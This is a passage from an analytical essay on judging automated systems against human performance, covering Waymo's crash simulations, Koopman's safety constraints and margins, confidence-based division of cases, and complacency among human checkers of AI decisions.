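Waymo first simulated how its car would have handled real fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, the car avoided 82% of the simulated crashes and made another 10% less severe. It made no difference in the remaining 8%, where another vehicle hit it from behind. Some of the original drivers may have been drunk or distracted, so Waymo repeated the simulations with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver.

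Waymo (2022) reported that its car avoided more collisions than NIEON and did more to reduce the risk of serious injury. The full study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (April 2026), covers only collisions in which the car had to respond to someone else's sudden action, and excludes those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Waymo's system could have a lower crash total than NIEON and still have crashes that NIEON would have avoided. Waymo would have to compare the two crash by crash to find out.

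NIEON also starts each simulation at the Waymo car's speed and position. If the car drives too fast past a school, so does NIEON. The test can therefore show that the car brakes at least as well as an attentive person once a child runs out, but not that a careful person would have been going at the same speed. This limitation underlies Koopman's objection to Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash. A reference driver that set its own speed could remove the limitation, but engineers would first have to agree how slowly a careful person drives past a school.

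### Several requirements at once

Koopman would require an automated vehicle to meet a whole list of constraints, each with its own threshold.

| Constraint | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | More statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles cause |
| Defensive driving | Crashes that a competent commercial driver would reasonably have avoided |
| No transfer of risk | A substantive increase in risk for an identifiable group of road users |
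| No unreasonable risk | Unresolved defects of the kind that lead to a recall |
| Obeying road rules | Violations that a reasonable driver would not have had good reason to commit |
| No negligence | Behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Industry standards | Ignoring the relevant safety and security standards |
| Safety of the whole transport system | More total harm because people travel further or leave safer buses and trains |

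Koopman borrows the idea of "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who proposed looking for a solution that is good enough in every required respect instead of one that scores best on a single measure. People need both air and water, and extra air does not help someone dying of thirst. Similarly, a large reduction in crashes would not excuse a car that regularly ran red lights.

He also explains why some of the constraints cannot replace the others. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous even if the cars had no particular defect that a regulator could order the manufacturer to fix. Only a comparison of overall risk would reveal this, but such a comparison can miss a specific defect when the overall record is good.

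The main drawback is delay. If a car has a 90% chance of meeting each of the eight constraints by next year, and the chances are independent, it has only a 43% chance of meeting all eight. When the car already causes much less harm than human drivers, waiting for its manufacturer to meet the last constraint will lead to avoidable injuries. There is also no limit on the benefits that may be lost to satisfy a constraint that nothing may outweigh. Taken literally, such a constraint could keep a car that would save thousands of lives off the road because of a few harmless violations.

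Koopman answers that each threshold should be reasonable, and that once a car meets all the constraints there is no reason to wait for further improvement. This helps, and words such as "substantive" and "justifiable" leave room for judgement. But some items suit an absolute rule much better than others. A manufacturer can stop its cars running red lights, but it has little control over how many people give up the bus. A city could address the loss of bus passengers through fares or road charges without banning a safer car.

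When a machine fails a constraint, regulators can also restrict it, as the Austin school district wanted for Waymo's cars. Requiring a machine to meet several constraints at once is therefore easiest to defend when failing one leads to a restriction that fits the problem.

### A margin of 10 to 100 times

A safety margin limits the number of new errors but not the cases in which they occur. If the human makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, a machine that has to be ten times better may make at most 50, and one that has to be 100 times better may make at most five. Under either standard, all of the machine's errors could be new, meaning that they occur in cases the human decides correctly.

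A margin also gives groups some protection. If a machine causes at most a tenth of the harm that humans cause, a group that suffered at least a tenth of the old harm is no worse off, even if all the new harm falls on it. With a factor of 100, the same holds for any group that suffered at least 1%. Pedestrians account for nearly a fifth of American road deaths, so a factor of ten would protect them as a whole. If 500 of 40,000 victims are schoolchildren (1.25%), only the factor of 100 guarantees that their risk does not rise.

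Koopman argues for such margins in *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023). He gives several reasons for a factor of ten:

- People want a car that is better than they believe their own driving to be.
- Crashes involving automated cars attract more publicity than similar crashes by human drivers.
- A defect can make a manufacturer liable for a whole fleet.
- Nobody knows before deployment exactly how safe a car will be.

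The second factor of ten allows for error in the prediction. Engineers who expect their car to be 100 times safer may find that it is only ten times safer in real traffic. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023), a set of notes from a talk at MIT, divides the margin slightly differently, with one factor for uncertainty about performance and the other for the redistribution of risk.

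Not all of these reasons support a legal requirement. Bad publicity and lawsuits are good reasons for a company to be cautious, but weak reasons for a regulator to forbid a car that would prevent injuries. Uncertainty is a better reason, at least for a new fleet. Protecting small groups is also a good reason, though a group-wise test protects them more directly where there are enough data.

The margin would also exclude machines with large benefits if it were applied to measured results. Waymo's figures imply about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 19 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars would meet a tenfold requirement for serious crashes but not for all injury crashes, and they would not meet a hundredfold requirement for either. Keeping the cars off the road for that reason would make few people safer. Koopman's larger factor makes more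 sense as a target for engineers before deployment than as a threshold for measured results.

### Giving the machine only some of the cases

A hospital can avoid many new errors by letting the machine decide only the cases where its confidence is high. Suppose the machine decides 8,000 of the 10,000 cases and gets ten wrong, where the human would have got 250 wrong. The human decides the other 2,000 and gets 250 wrong.

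| | Human alone | Cases divided | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 260 | 100 |
| New errors | 0 | About 10 | Up to 95 |
| Cases the human decides | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the human would also have made five of the machine's 100 errors. Compared with full replacement, dividing the cases avoids about 85 new errors but leaves 160 more errors in total.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a new error is than one the human would have made anyway. If an error the human would have made counts as 1 and a new error counts as *w*, the weighted errors total 250 + 10*w* for the divided system and 5 + 95*w* for the machine alone. These totals are equal when *w* is about 2.9, so someone who thinks a new error is less than about three times as bad should let the machine decide everything. It is hard to see why a new error should count three times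 as much when the injuries are equally serious.

There are better reasons to divide the cases. The machine's least confident cases may include unusual ones that its tests hardly covered, so its measured advantage on them may be less reliable. The human also has far fewer cases to decide and can spend up to five times as long on each. To do as well as the machine on these 2,000 cases, she would have to reduce her errors from 250 to 90, or from 12.5% to 4.5%. More time or a second opinion might achieve part of this reduction, but the hospital would have to measure how much.

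The plan also needs a machine that is rarely both confident and wrong. Shi and colleagues compared language models' stated confidence in their right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, Anthropic's Sonnet had higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time, and Google's Gemini 68%. The division in the example corresponds to about 85% on the same measure. With a weaker signal, more of the machine's errors would end up among the cases nobody checks. A very cautious threshold reduces this problem but also the benefit. In the Danish chest X-ray study, the AI made no new misses when it cleared only about 9% of the images.

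Another way to divide the work is by type of task. In Utah's prescription scheme, for example, the AI renews only certain prescriptions that a patient already has. Dividing work this way also suits a staged handover, in which doctors check the AI's early decisions for each class of drug and step back once it has done well enough.

Such a stage provides stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Suppose doctors check 250 renewals of blood-pressure drugs and find no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. This shows that the AI does better than a human who gets 5% wrong, but not that new errors are rare. It also provides no evidence about another class of drug, where a missed side effect may be more dangerous. And doctors who see only the same record as the AI would miss a new symptom that nobody had asked the patient about. Staging exposes fewer people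 to an early fault, but each stage must provide enough evidence to justify the next.

### Human checks and complacency

Many laws and hospitals require a person to check every decision, in order to keep the machine's lower error rate while protecting against new errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare faults with full attention for more than about half an hour. The more reliable the machine becomes, the less practice the checker gets and the more she trusts it.

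Improving a machine can therefore make the combination worse before it makes it better. The figures here are invented:

| Machine errors in 10,000 cases | Share the checker catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 100 | 20% | 80 |

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. As Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes it, a better AI can leave a company worse off if its employees put in less effort.

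Checkers also introduce errors when they overrule correct decisions. If the machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and the checker catches 30, she reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 30 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 0.3%. Some specialists in human–machine systems therefore conclude that a high-stakes tool should take over a decision only if it is significantly better than a proficient human, so that its safety does not depend on the checker.

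Recent experiments support the worry about deference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how urgently simulated patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. Participants could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results, and some also saw notes on the relevant data, but they gave more weight to the AI's prediction than to any of this information. Most were students and each judged only ten cases, so the study tests immediate deference rather than the effect of boredom during a long shift.

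Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in judgements about AI safety. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers from the model. With a different form of help from Gemini, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on the questions the models got right, so overall accuracy changed by only a few points. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its checkers had become worse at catching the machine's errors. The way the researchers assigned people to these conditions doesn't prove that the help caused the declines, but similar results with two models and two kinds of help make this plausible.

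There is also a case for keeping people involved. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for judging human and machine together, as two layers of protection. If a person notices 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI notices 70%, only 6% of the hazards (0.2 × 0.3) go unnoticed by both, provided their misses are independent.

That condition did not hold in Shi and colleagues' data, where human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41. With the same correlation in Radpour's example, both would miss about 13.5% of hazards. This is better than the person's 20%, but the improvement is less than half of that expected if errors were independent. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit disappears if people defer to the AI when it is wrong. The calculation suits hazard warnings better than most decisions, because it counts only misses and treats a false alarm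 as a minor nuisance.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is better evidence that people and AI can work well together, but it cannot show how much the radiologists added because the AI never worked alone.

Human checks can work, but a hospital can't assume they do. It would need to test the staff and the machine together, including on cases the machine gets wrong, and count both the errors the staff catch and the correct decisions they overrule. It should help to have staff decide before they see the machine's answer, as in an audit for new errors, but this requires most of the labour the machine was meant to save. If the hospital cannot show that the check catches more errors than it adds, it should judge the machine as though it were deciding alone.
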